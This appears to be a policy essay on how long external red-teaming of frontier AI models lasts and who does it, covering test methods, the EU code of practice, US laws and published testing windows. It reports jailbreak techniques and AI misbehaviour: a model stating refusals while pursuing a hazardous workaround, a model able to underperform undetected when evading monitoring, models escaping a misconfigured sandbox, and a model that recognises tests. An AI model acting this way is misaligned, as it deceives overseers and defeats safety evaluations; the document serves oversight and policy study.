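# Minimum Length and Independence Requirements for External Red-Teaming Before Frontier AI Deployment

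## What external red-teaming is and how a test runs

External red-teaming is adversarial testing of an artificial intelligence model by people outside the company that built it. The testers probe the model, usually before release, to find dangerous capabilities, harmful behaviour or safeguards that fail under attack. The practice matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the most capable of their time. The developer is the company that trains and releases such a model, and the testing organisation is the outside non-profit group, commercial firm or government institute that tests it.

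Developers largely decide for themselves how long external testers get with a model and which testers to invite. One proposal would require at least four weeks of testing by at least two independent organisations before a frontier model is deployed. Whether those minimums are sensible depends a good deal on how testers spend their time.

### Red-teaming and its neighbours

The method most similar to red-teaming is the benchmark test, a fixed list of questions or tasks that testers put to every model in the same form, usually with software to grade the answers, so that scores are comparable across models. Red-teaming gives up that comparability so that testers can follow leads. *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the British communications regulator Ofcom, describes the work as bespoke, with testers changing their prompts as results come in. For example, if a model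 refuses less often when requests begin with "tell me a story about", testers can spend the rest of the session on requests for stories.

People use "red-teaming" in both a narrow and a wide sense. Nine countries and the European Union run the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has issued guidance for outside testers. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), as the guidance is titled, reserves "red-team testing" for attacks on safeguards and lists it separately from tests of capability and behaviour. The wide sense covers all three, and it fits the argument about release better because a testing organisation often does several of them in the same few days.

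Developers also attack their own models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, acknowledges that in-house teams know their systems far better than outsiders do, and says that outside assessment complements their work without replacing it. Outsiders bring other methods and specialist knowledge. OpenAI adds that an outside check protects a company against confirming what it already believes.

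An audit covers more than a red-team exercise, which tests a model and its safeguards and can find failures even when the developer's paperwork is in order. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework that covers both the process by which an organisation designs, develops and deploys a system and the outcomes the system produces. An auditor may therefore find fault with a developer whose model behaves well.

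Red-teamers examine a model's dangerous capabilities, harmful tendencies and safeguards. Dangerous capabilities are things the model can do when no safeguards restrain it, such as designing DNA sequences that evade the screening tools of commercial DNA suppliers. Harmful tendencies are things it does without being asked. NPR's September 2026 report *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* gives lying and taking on unassigned tasks as examples. Safeguards are the measures that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully, chiefly trained refusals and the filters around the model. Testers try to get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts written for that purpose. Ofcom describes several, including role play and instructions to avoid any language of refusal, and notes that models that resist each jailbreak alone often fail when testers combine them.

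A capability test needs the safeguards off, because otherwise the tester measures the model's refusals instead of its ability, while a safeguard test needs them on, in the form that users will encounter. One version of a model rarely works for both, and each extra version takes more of the testers' time.

### One engagement, from contract to retest

Before testing starts, the developer and the testing organisation agree on confidentiality, scope, dates, which versions of the model are available and what the testers may publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, expect shared standards to cut the time both sides spend negotiating. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests what models can do in biology, publishes its terms in advance. It chooses its own methods and shows the developer its report before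 publication so that the developer can point out confidential business information, but the developer has no right to remove bad results. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies the capabilities of AI systems, told NPR that outside testers often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release, so a slow negotiation leaves less time for testing.

The testing window opens when the testers get working access to a snapshot, a saved version of the model from a given moment in training. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio had access to two snapshots of GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's biological content filters switched off. Testers first need to check that the model works properly, because a faulty configuration or a compressed copy can make it perform below its real level. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises them to compare a few early results with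 the developer's own scores. The developer may also supply a new snapshot during the window, and the testers must then decide which results still hold and which they need to produce again.

Next, the testers design tests or adapt existing ones. Much of this stage is elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do through better prompts, tools, more computing power or further training. Testers work by trial and error, changing the wording of a task or the amount of reasoning the model may do, checking the result, noting what changed and trying again. If they tune their prompts on the same questions they later report, they will overstate what the model can do, which the International Network lists among the most common elicitation mistakes. It recommends splitting the questions, with two to five for initial exploration, about 70 to 80% for tuning, and the remaining 20 to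 30% untouched until the final run. This approach is sound, but it leaves most of the testers' work out of the reported score.

Developing new tests takes the most time. Charnock and colleagues judge that testers given three weeks or less usually lack the time to invent methods, adapt old ones, rerun failed tests or build special scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through a long task), so they rely on public benchmarks and stock prompts. SecureBio could do a fair amount in its eight days with GPT-5.5 because it already had a set of biology tests.

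Testers debug throughout the process. The UK AI Security Institute's *Autonomous Systems Evaluation Standard* tells test writers to run their tests on a frontier model and check the logs by hand for connection errors, broken tools and other faults that might make the model underperform. Faults can also inflate a model's score, for instance when it finds a file of solutions left in the test environment. They can also cause harm outside the test. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Irregular, one of its outside cybersecurity testers, had misconfigured a supposedly sealed environment, and that models had reached the public internet from it. To catch faults, testers usually alternate small trial runs with larger ones until the results look right. Extra staff can speed this up only to a point, because each round depends on the results of the previous one.

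Computing accounts for part of the time a full run takes. Models can answer the same question differently each time, so SecureBio asked GPT-5.5 its knowledge questions at least ten times and ran a set of protein-design tasks at least twenty times. Manual attack is slower, and three SecureBio scientists with 36 years of combined laboratory experience spent a total of about 22 hours in open-ended conversation with the snapshots, or roughly one working day each.

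Someone then has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the model wrote and did. In the GPT-5.5 test, the model stated a refusal in every run of one protein-design task, but it often went on to research an "alternative" workflow that met many of the criteria for the original, hazardous goal. Scoring only the refusals would have made the safeguard appear to work. Software can scan transcripts in bulk, but people must still judge a sample themselves and compare their verdicts with the software's.

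After reviewing the testers' report, the developer can act on the findings, which is the purpose of the earlier stages. It can retrain the model, tighten a filter, limit who gets access or delay the release, and the testers can then check whether the fix works. Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute described this to NPR as a cycle of testing, fixing and testing again. The cycle often ends early. Experts told Ofcom that firms sometimes skip the fixes because they are eager to deploy. OpenAI does reuse some findings by rerunning jailbreaks from earlier rounds against the new model, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). But outside testers need days between the report and the launch to retest, so they can't do it if the testing window closes on the eve of release.

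Sometimes a whole part of the testing happens only after release has begun. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers the model's capabilities before release, but SecureBio measured its biology safeguards only after OpenAI had given access to a first, limited group of users. The model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while the best performers refuse more than 90%.

### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

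How much a tester can learn in a day depends on how much access to the model the developer gives them. With black-box access, the tester sends prompts and reads the responses. The developer can also let them test versions without filters or trained refusals, and read the model's written reasoning. SecureBio's conversations with GPT-5.5 are an example of black-box testing.

Grey-box access gives the tester some of the model's internals, such as log-probabilities, from which the tester can calculate how likely the model was to produce a given word. If a model gives a certain dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts, a black-box tester would need about 10,000 samples to see it once, while a tester with log-probabilities can estimate the chance of that exact answer from a single pass. Charnock and colleagues also count fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access. This fine-tuning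 can remove trained refusals and reveal what the model can do without them.

White-box access is full access to the model's internal states and training signals. For example, a tester can look for activity patterns associated with lying, or alter the internal state directly to see whether a hidden behaviour appears. Researchers have used such methods on models whose weights are public. Charnock and colleagues wrote that, as of January 2026, no outside tester had tried them on a closed model. The obstacle is security, because the same access could help someone reconstruct the model.

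The same authors define three access levels by combining these depths of access with how much the developer tells the testers. AL1 combines black-box access with minimal information, and they think it might be enough for a minor update or a low-risk model. AL2, for large jumps in capability, combines grey-box access with substantial information, such as a detailed account of the developer's own test methods. AL3 combines white-box access with nearly all information, including full internal reports, and would suit cases where the decision to release depends on the result. The scheme is less settled on time. They give AL1 a window of at least 20 business days, the European Union's example of an adequate period, yet they also describe AL1 as leaving too little time to rerun tests or design new ones.

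Deeper access to the model can save testers some days. Log-probabilities reduce the number of samples they need, and good documentation spares them a week of guessing how the model is set up. But deeper access compensates poorly for a very short test, because testers need time to use it. A tester with four days cannot read a thousand pages of internal results. Some flaws, such as backdoors (hidden triggers that change the model's behaviour), are very hard to find through prompts alone, however long the test lasts.

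Readers can infer little about the amount of testing from the length of the testing window unless they also know how many people worked in it and how many queries their computing budget allowed. Charnock and colleagues assume a constant team when they compare windows, so more days mean more expert hours, but real teams vary a great deal. Ofcom reports that before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI had 50 outside specialists test the model for 10 to 40 hours each over six months. That totals 500 to 2,000 hours, at most about a year's work for one full-time employee.

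### False negatives

A false negative is a test result that reports no problem where one exists. The GPT-5.6 Sol engagement nearly produced one. SecureBio asked the model to design genetic sequences that evade DNA screening. The version meant for launch refused. A version without trained refusals set a record, and on most attempts it found a known but impractical way past a commercial screening tool. If SecureBio had received only the launch version, it would have had no evidence of this ability, and a user with a good jailbreak might have discovered it first.

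A test can miss a model's abilities because the model refuses, elicitation is weak, tools are broken, or the model recognises the test and adjusts its behaviour. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra, when pushed to evade monitoring, could underperform on purpose without detection. The most common cause may be too few attempts. If a jailbreak works with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. A tester has about a 10% chance of finding a jailbreak that works one time in a hundred after ten tries, and about a 95% chance after 300. OpenAI applies the same logic in its own test against adaptive attackers, where the model passes at a given number of attempts only if it withstands all of them.

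One working jailbreak proves that the safeguard can fail, but a clean result is only as strong as the search behind it. As an invented example, suppose a model has a 50% chance of having a serious flaw. A clean result from a shallow test that catches 30% of such flaws lowers that chance to about 41%, while a clean result from a test that catches 90% lowers it to about 9%. A press release would read the same for both tests: outside experts examined the model and found nothing serious. SecureBio was more careful about GPT-5.5, writing that it had not systematically tested resistance to jailbreaks and was therefore unsure whether a highly motivated user could get round the safeguards.

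Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit group that studies loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very hard to generalize results much beyond the settings in which the test took place. Longer and deeper tests do not remove this difficulty, but more time and better access can raise the odds of catching a flaw. A minimum requirement tries to guarantee some of that time and access before anyone knows what a particular model is like, so it has to specify how long outsiders must have with the model and who they must be.

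## What laws, codes and standards say about test length and outside testers

The proposal's four-week minimum matches an example in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is not a law. The code describes "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most evaluations. The requirement for two organisations has no source of similar standing. The closest text appears to be an open letter of September 2026, whose signatories want frontier developers to bring in "multiple evaluation organizations".

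### Proposals before the European code

The idea of a minimum testing period predates the code. In 2023 Toby Shevlane and colleagues suggested that regulators or industry bodies could set one for frontier models before release, and that it could also cover how long outsiders have access. NTIA, the US Commerce Department's agency for telecommunications policy, quoted the suggestion in a report on AI accountability, along with comments submitted by two groups. GovAI, a research centre on AI policy, recommended that developers have outsiders audit both their models and their governance, before and after deployment. ARC, a research non-profit, thought it could be important to require measurements of dangerous capabilities before anyone trains or releases a model far ahead of existing ones. None of the passages NTIA quotes gives a minimum number of weeks or testers.

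Companies jointly made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. These include pledges to support external red-teaming and third-party evaluation, as Koivula and Tlaie (2025) note in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*. The commitments are voluntary and leave the amount of testing to each company, so a developer that gave one organisation three days with a model could fairly claim to have met them.

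### The AI Act and the code of practice

In Europe, the binding law is the AI Act, whose duties for developers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The strictest duties apply to models "with systemic risk", roughly the most capable models, whose failures could cause large-scale harm. Their developers must evaluate them, test them adversarially, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The Act does not specify how many days testing must last. Its preamble allows either internal or independent external testing, so the case for outside testers rests mainly on the code that accompanies the Act.

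Independent experts drafted that code for the European Commission, which published it on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter covers dangerous capabilities and is available in an unofficial web edition, the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, says developers have a strong incentive to sign because European regulators will assume that a developer who follows the code complies with the Act. A developer that does not sign has the same legal duties and must show in some other way that it meets them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral have all signed.

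The drafters assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 developers, but the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 floating point operations (a count of the calculations used in training). The drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. A month of outside testing for each of a dozen developers' best models is a modest demand on the supply of testers, but the demand would be very large for hundreds of models unless the Commission raises the threshold, as the drafters want, or exempts most of the models.

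### Twenty business days as an example

The 20 days come from Appendix 3.4, in which signatories promise their evaluation teams adequate access to the model, information, computing, staff and time. The time must be enough "to competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" the evaluations, and the amount depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an example of a period appropriate for most systemic risks and methods.

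The words "for example" and "most" prevent this sentence from setting a fixed minimum, since a developer can always argue that its case is an exception. But the example still matters, because the glossary of the Safety and Security chapter defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary" for assessing or reducing the risk. Under that definition, the sentence means that most evaluations need at least four working weeks. A developer's lawyers would probably reply with the chapter's third recital, which makes the degree of scrutiny proportionate to the risk. That argument would be reasonable for a minor model but weak for one that sets new records.

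A developer that allows less time may have to defend the choice. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises signatories, can request the detailed description they keep of their evaluations and results. It can therefore find out that a team had six days, even if the developer never announced it.

The appendix applies the period to each risk evaluation rather than to the model as a whole. A developer can have one team examine cyberattacks and another examine biological weapons during the same 20 days, so testing for both delays the release no more than testing for one. A team may be entitled to more than 20 days if it needs to invent a new method, and may need less if it is rerunning an established test on a slightly changed model.

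The list of activities also ends with analysis, leaving out the contract negotiations before a test and the repairs after it. The code covers repairs separately. A developer that finds the risks unacceptable must add safeguards and assess the risks again, reusing any earlier results that still hold. The 20-day example sets aside no days for these steps, so a developer that treats it as the whole schedule has no time left for them.

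Two similar periods elsewhere in the chapter apply to steps other than testing. A developer must finish approving its safety framework, the document that sets out how it manages risk, within four weeks of notifying the Commission that its model falls under the rules. The drafters also give a public call lasting 20 business days as an example of an early search for outside evaluators. A developer could keep to both periods and still give its testers only a few days with the model.

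### Outside evaluators, with no set number

The 20-day example applies to any team that evaluates a model, including the developer's own staff. Under Appendix 3.5, signatories must also ensure that qualified "independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk, in addition to internal evaluations, unless an exemption applies. Signatories must give these evaluators adequate access, information and time under the terms of Appendix 3.4, so the 20-day example covers them too. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and the model's replies without permission. Otherwise a developer could learn the questions and train the model on them.

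To qualify, an evaluator needs significant expertise in the risk concerned, technical skill and experience in evaluating models, adequate information security, and an agreement to protect commercial secrets if it will see any. Typical credentials listed for evaluation teams in general include a doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of relevant work. The glossary's definition of independence requires that the evaluator have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer and be free from its control in reaching conclusions. It mentions contracts and conflict-of-interest policies as ways to secure that freedom. The definition alone does not settle how a tester paid by the developer can have no financial dependence on it.

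Appendix 3.5 refers to evaluators in the plural but does not specify how many a developer needs. In practice, specialisation may determine the number. The chapter lists four risks that every signatory must consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Few testing organisations have significant expertise in all four, so a developer that follows the appendix will often use two or more organisations. Each may still be the only outsider examining a particular risk, and if the biology testers miss something, the cybersecurity testers are unlikely to catch it. The proposal for two organisations could mean two per model, which developers following the code may often have already, or two per risk, which Appendix 3.5 does not require.

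### Two ways to release without outside evaluators

The first exemption is for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed. Developers make this comparison separately for each risk, as set out in Appendix 2. A new model might therefore need no outside test for biology but still need one for hacking.

The developer starts with a safe reference model, which must either have been on the market before the chapter was published or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result. The developer must also know the model well, which is assumed if the developer built it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

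The new model must then meet three conditions. First, the developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause the harm. Second, the model's scores on up-to-date benchmarks for general ability and for the risk in question must be no higher than the reference model's, apart from a negligible margin of error. Third, there must be no known difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would materially increase the risk. The developer must allow a safety margin for uncertain measurements but may disregard small gains in ability that do not materially increase the risk.

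Most true frontier models should fail the second condition, because they score higher than anything before them. The exemption suits smaller and cheaper versions of an existing model, which a four-week minimum without a similar exemption would also cover. But the developer makes the comparison itself, using the quick benchmarks that external red-teaming is meant to improve on. Those benchmarks might not show, for example, that a safeguard has become easier to break.

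If a reference model turns out to be less safe than the developer thought, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the tests it skipped. During that time, the model that relied on the original reference can apparently stay on the market without the outside evaluation it would otherwise have needed.

The other exemption lets a developer go ahead without outside testing if it searches early, promptly notifies the evaluators it identifies and still fails to appoint a qualified one. It must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it doesn't have to delay the release. A strict two-organisation rule would also need a way to handle a shortage of testers, or the shortage would stop releases. An exemption like this one would weaken the rule most in the fields with the fewest testers.

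Small companies get no general release from Appendix 3.5. They may contact the AI Office, which may offer support or resources.

### Drafts, enforcement and later guidance

The drafters moved away from numerical targets. In the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), they left out key performance indicators, strengthened reporting duties, and told readers not to expect such indicators in the final version. That draft had 16 commitments for developers of models with systemic risk, while the final Safety and Security chapter has ten. The final text still gives 20 business days as an example, but in a heavily qualified sentence, which fits this preference for describing good practice and asking developers to account for what they do.

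METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, has put a sample safety framework into the public domain. The framework was first based on the code's third draft and later updated, and it has headings for adequate evaluation resources and independent external assessors. A company that adopts such a framework turns the code's general terms into its own written policy, which outsiders can then compare with its conduct.

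The Commission could not enforce the Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and other information, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself if the information is insufficient. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before the duties began have a transitional period.

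The AI Office sent its first formal requests on 29 August 2026. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent external evaluations. The Commission has not named the companies that received it. The requests start an inquiry and are not a finding that anyone broke the law.

News reports differ on how many developers had to answer questions about safety. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety and security measures. Mondaq links that figure to separate requests about copyright and training data. Mondaq's account is more detailed, and a smaller number would fit the drafters' estimate of 5 to 15 developers, so probably far fewer than 30 companies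 had to explain their external tests.

The Commission is also clarifying terms that the code left open. According to Arab 48, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said in October 2026 that the Commission was guiding companies on how to evaluate their models and how long this takes. Such guidance could turn the 20-day example into a working expectation without any change to the code. The code's drafters recommended reviewing it about every two years.

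The AI Office has gone further on independence by proposing a scoring system for outside evaluators, which it presented to experts from 19 organisations at a workshop on 15 July 2026. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, the scores would cover qualifications and freedom from the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The experts asked, among other things, how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office published its response on 21 October and says its current views may change. A scoring system would make it easier to decide whether an organisation counts towards a minimum of one or two outside evaluators, which the glossary definition leaves to judgement.

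The European Commission's *Call for participants* seeks expert advice on embedded evaluations, in which outsiders have continuing access inside a company. Regulators may therefore rely less on a fixed testing period before release, even before they decide how long it should be.

### Standards written by and for testers

Governments have also written guidance for testers. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which began in November 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes, completed its first best-practice document, on automated evaluation, in July 2026. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes the network's best-practice documents as support for third-party evaluators. The first document's advice can make a test more reliable, but it does not require developers to allow testing.

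Testing organisations have also tried to set their own terms. Transluce, a non-profit that founded and chairs an association called the AI Evaluator Forum, describes the Forum's AEF-1 (December 2025) on its *Governance* page as a standard and checklist for independent third-party evaluations. METR (2025), whose staff helped to write AEF-1, lists its subjects as independence, access and transparency. The "minimum operating conditions" in the standard's full title are conditions on the relationship between the tester and the company it tests.

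Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic, quotes some of the wording in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*. Two conditions are that the company under test "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator" and that the evaluator clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest. A checklist question also covers staff who work for both the evaluator and the company or its direct competitors. Bak-Coleman objects that this question misses people who have recently left the company or are waiting for a job offer from it. He also points out that the control condition applies only to the company under test. A rival could control the evaluator without breaking that condition, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake the rival held. Under a rule that requires two independent organisations, both could pass the same incomplete check.

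AEF-1 is voluntary. It applies only when a tester or developer adopts it, though a regulator could later refer to it in a binding rule.

AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) comes closest to requiring two organisations. It was published on 18 September, soon after several company leaders had called for embedded evaluators, and has more than 100 signatories, including the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. Its second condition is that frontier companies draw on different viewpoints and kinds of expertise, including by embedding several evaluation organisations "across a range of priority risk areas". The signatories also want companies to let evaluators report where their conclusions differ from each other's and from those of the company's staff.

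The letter supports the principle behind the proposal more clearly than it supports the number. Several organisations across a range of risks could mean one for biology and one for hacking, as under the European code. The request to report disagreements makes sense mainly if some of their work overlaps, but the letter does not require two organisations to examine the same risk. It also sets no minimum window before release, because it concerns evaluators with continuing access. Some signatories lead or work for testing organisations that would get more work from such a rule, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, although they signed in a personal capacity. The number of signatures is therefore weak evidence that two organisations find more than one does, though this is no reason to dismiss the argument.

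The letter is more exact about independence. At a minimum, frontier companies should not own or govern the evaluators, have other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on the findings.

### American laws and proposals

California's SB 53 is the most important American law in force for frontier developers. Kodama and Chen (2026) explain in *Frontier AI safety regulations* that it covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10^26 floating point operations, and that developers with large revenues have stricter duties. These larger developers must publish a framework that includes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also report to what extent outside evaluators took part. Because both duties only require disclosure, a developer that used no outside testers could apparently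 comply by saying so, although the publicity might be unwelcome.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's approach. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. Annual audits give outsiders a regular role, but a frontier developer may release several models between audits. Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the outsiders themselves. SB 813 proposed that state-approved private bodies certify developers, and AB 1405 proposed that AI auditors register with the state.

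The federal government has influenced when models are released without having a general rule on testing. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *A Federal Framework for Governing Frontier AI* reports that in June 2026 the White House in effect limited the release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models. Officials also asked OpenAI to delay GPT-5.6. Third Way, a centre-left think tank, calls this kind of governance ad hoc and proposes mandatory review before release, either by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) or by independent verification organisations. CAISI currently vets models only with their developers' consent, and Third Way considers its $15 million budget too small for systematic work.

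Another proposed framework would make a CAISI evaluation compulsory before release. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy group that commented on the framework, notes that CAISI could not block a release and that developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. Such a deadline is almost the opposite of a four-week minimum, which makes developers wait in order to protect the testers' time. It puts the developer's schedule first, so testers who are short of staff lose their chance to evaluate the model. The institute concludes that the requirement would bind developers only as far as CAISI had the capacity to keep up.

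The federal approach remains voluntary for now. In late September 2026 President Trump presented the White House Accord, which executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed. They promised to monitor what their systems can do and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", as quoted by NPR, on their safety practices. A company could keep this promise by working with only one organisation, which could assess its practices without attacking a particular model before release.

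Industry guidance is similarly flexible. The Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes how its members use third-party assessments "where appropriate" to support their own tests of a model's capabilities and safeguards. It emphasizes "fit-for-purpose" assessments, which leaves the developer to decide when outsiders are needed and what they should do.

### Status of the main texts

| Text | Status | Terms on time, number or independence |
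|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Binding; enforceable by the Commission since August 2026 | Evaluation and adversarial testing of models with systemic risk; no number of days |
| EU code of practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary; a recognised way to comply with the Act | At least 20 business days as an example; independent external evaluators, with exemptions and no set number |
| California's SB 53 | Binding | Large developers disclose their use of outside evaluators |
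| New York's RAISE Act | Binding from January 2027 | Follows California's approach |
| Seoul commitments | Voluntary | Support for external red-teaming; amount left to each company |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | One independent external auditor or evaluator is enough |
| AEF-1 | Voluntary standard | No control of the evaluator by the company under test; disclosure of conflicts |
| AI Evaluator Forum letter | Proposal | Several embedded organisations across risk areas; no ownership or payment tied to findings |
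| Compulsory CAISI evaluation | Proposal | Government test before release; developers may proceed after a deadline |
| Third Way plan | Proposal | Mandatory review by CAISI or independent verification organisations |

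## The case for a fixed minimum of four weeks and two organisations

The European code gives 20 business days as an example and lets developers argue for an exception. Supporters of a fixed minimum object to that discretion, arguing that developers are racing to release, that testers who work by invitation cannot insist on more time, and that outsiders can check a number of days but not a word like "appropriate". The system cards that companies publish with new models now contain enough dates to test the claims about company behaviour.

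### Release pressure and goodwill

If one developer gives outside testers four weeks and a rival gives them one, the rival can launch first. Testing periods can therefore shrink even if every company would prefer longer ones. A minimum that bound all of them would remove this disadvantage, because they would all face the same wait. It would work less well if a serious competitor were not covered, so a national rule would have to apply to every frontier model sold in the country, wherever its developer is based.

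Some outside testing appears to have been rushed. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, quotes Anthropic as writing that it arranged outside testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at "fairly short notice" and with "very rapid turnaround". OpenAI said it had fixed a problem in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and that its own campaigns with outside red-teamers had confirmed that the launch version blocked all verified high-severity cyber jailbreaks. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI was unable to test that final version properly. Whatever the reason, the public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked.

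Testers are in a weak position to object to a short window, because they may have few rights and the developer can invite someone else next time. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published account. METR understood informally that the staff would check only for confidential information, and METR changed none of its conclusions. But it warned that OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the evaluation was not robust formal oversight.

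METR does not conclude that there should be a binding rule. It called the evaluation an excellent step forward and welcomed the chance to try this kind of testing without the friction of a formal oversight relationship. OpenAI had been fairly generous, supplying the model's raw chain of thought (its written reasoning), a "railfree" version and information about internal incidents. A company under a strict rule might supply only what the rule lists. Supporters of a minimum can answer that companies are least reliably generous when they are behind schedule, which is also when testers most need the time. Even so, losing this informal cooperation would be a real drawback of a strict rule.

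The simplest argument for a fixed minimum is that it is easy to verify. Anyone can check whether a window lasted 20 business days by counting from the day access began to the day it ended, and can count the organisations if the developer names them. Judging whether a window was "appropriate" is harder because a regulator has to weigh the risk and the testers' methods, which the developer usually knows better. Outsiders can also check some requirements that aren't numerical. For example, whether the testers received a version without safeguards is a yes-or-no question, and developers have answered it in surveys.

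### The record of testing windows

miclchen collected the windows that developers and testers have published, using Claude Opus 4.6 for the research and correcting the results after spot checks, and advises readers to consult the original documents. The table below relies on that list for most models and on the developers' own system cards for Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

| Model | Release | Outside tester | Time before release | Source |
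|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (history) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days | miclchen |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | Mostly within one week | miclchen |
| o3 | April 2025 | METR | 15 days by OpenAI's count, three weeks by METR's | miclchen |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | A week at most | miclchen |
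| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | Two weeks | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | 8 days; one week | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | CAISI | One week | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | miclchen |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | Apollo Research | 3 days | OpenAI |

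None of these testers reported 20 business days of work. METR came closest with GPT-5, which it could access four weeks before release and worked on for three of those weeks. Both three-day windows date from 2026, when models were far more capable than o1-preview, but the table is too small to establish a steady decline in access time. In 2024, METR had only six days with o1-preview, while some of the specialists who tested GPT-4o had access to early versions about ten weeks before launch.

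The table also leaves out engagements whose length was never published. METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, gives no duration. Testers have most reason to mention the length of a test when it limited their work, so the published testing windows may be shorter than usual. This weakens any claim about the average, but does little to weaken the claim that developers sometimes release leading models after giving a tester only a few days.

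Some developers report longer windows. The Future of Life Institute compared eight developers, partly through a survey, and recorded the longest continuous access that any outside tester had before release. The figure for OpenAI was more than two weeks and at most three. Google DeepMind reported more than three weeks and at most five, and xAI more than five. Neither Google DeepMind nor xAI named its testers, so readers cannot check the figures with them. Other testers of the same models may also have had much less time. For Llama 4, DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, the institute found no mention of outside testing.

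If xAI's answer is accurate, a company can give a tester more than five weeks and still compete, so a four-week minimum is practical. But the number of days is an incomplete measure of access, because Google DeepMind and xAI both capped how many queries their testers could send during these longer windows.

### Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. UK AISI had tested an early snapshot for three working days to see whether the model would sabotage AI safety research if a developer used it internally. The institute found no sabotage. The model mentioned being under evaluation in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Claude Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5.

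The model was nevertheless better than its predecessors at recognising tests when UK AISI asked it to. Given two conversations, one of them a test, it picked out the test 80% of the time, against 72% for Opus 4.5 and 62% for Sonnet 4.5. Given only a test conversation, it identified it as a test 45.5% of the time, while neither older model exceeded 15%. A model that can spot a test but rarely mentions it may behave better in tests than in real use, so the absence of sabotage is hard to interpret. The institute acknowledged this, and added that it had tried a limited number of scenarios and had tested only for sabotage of safety research.

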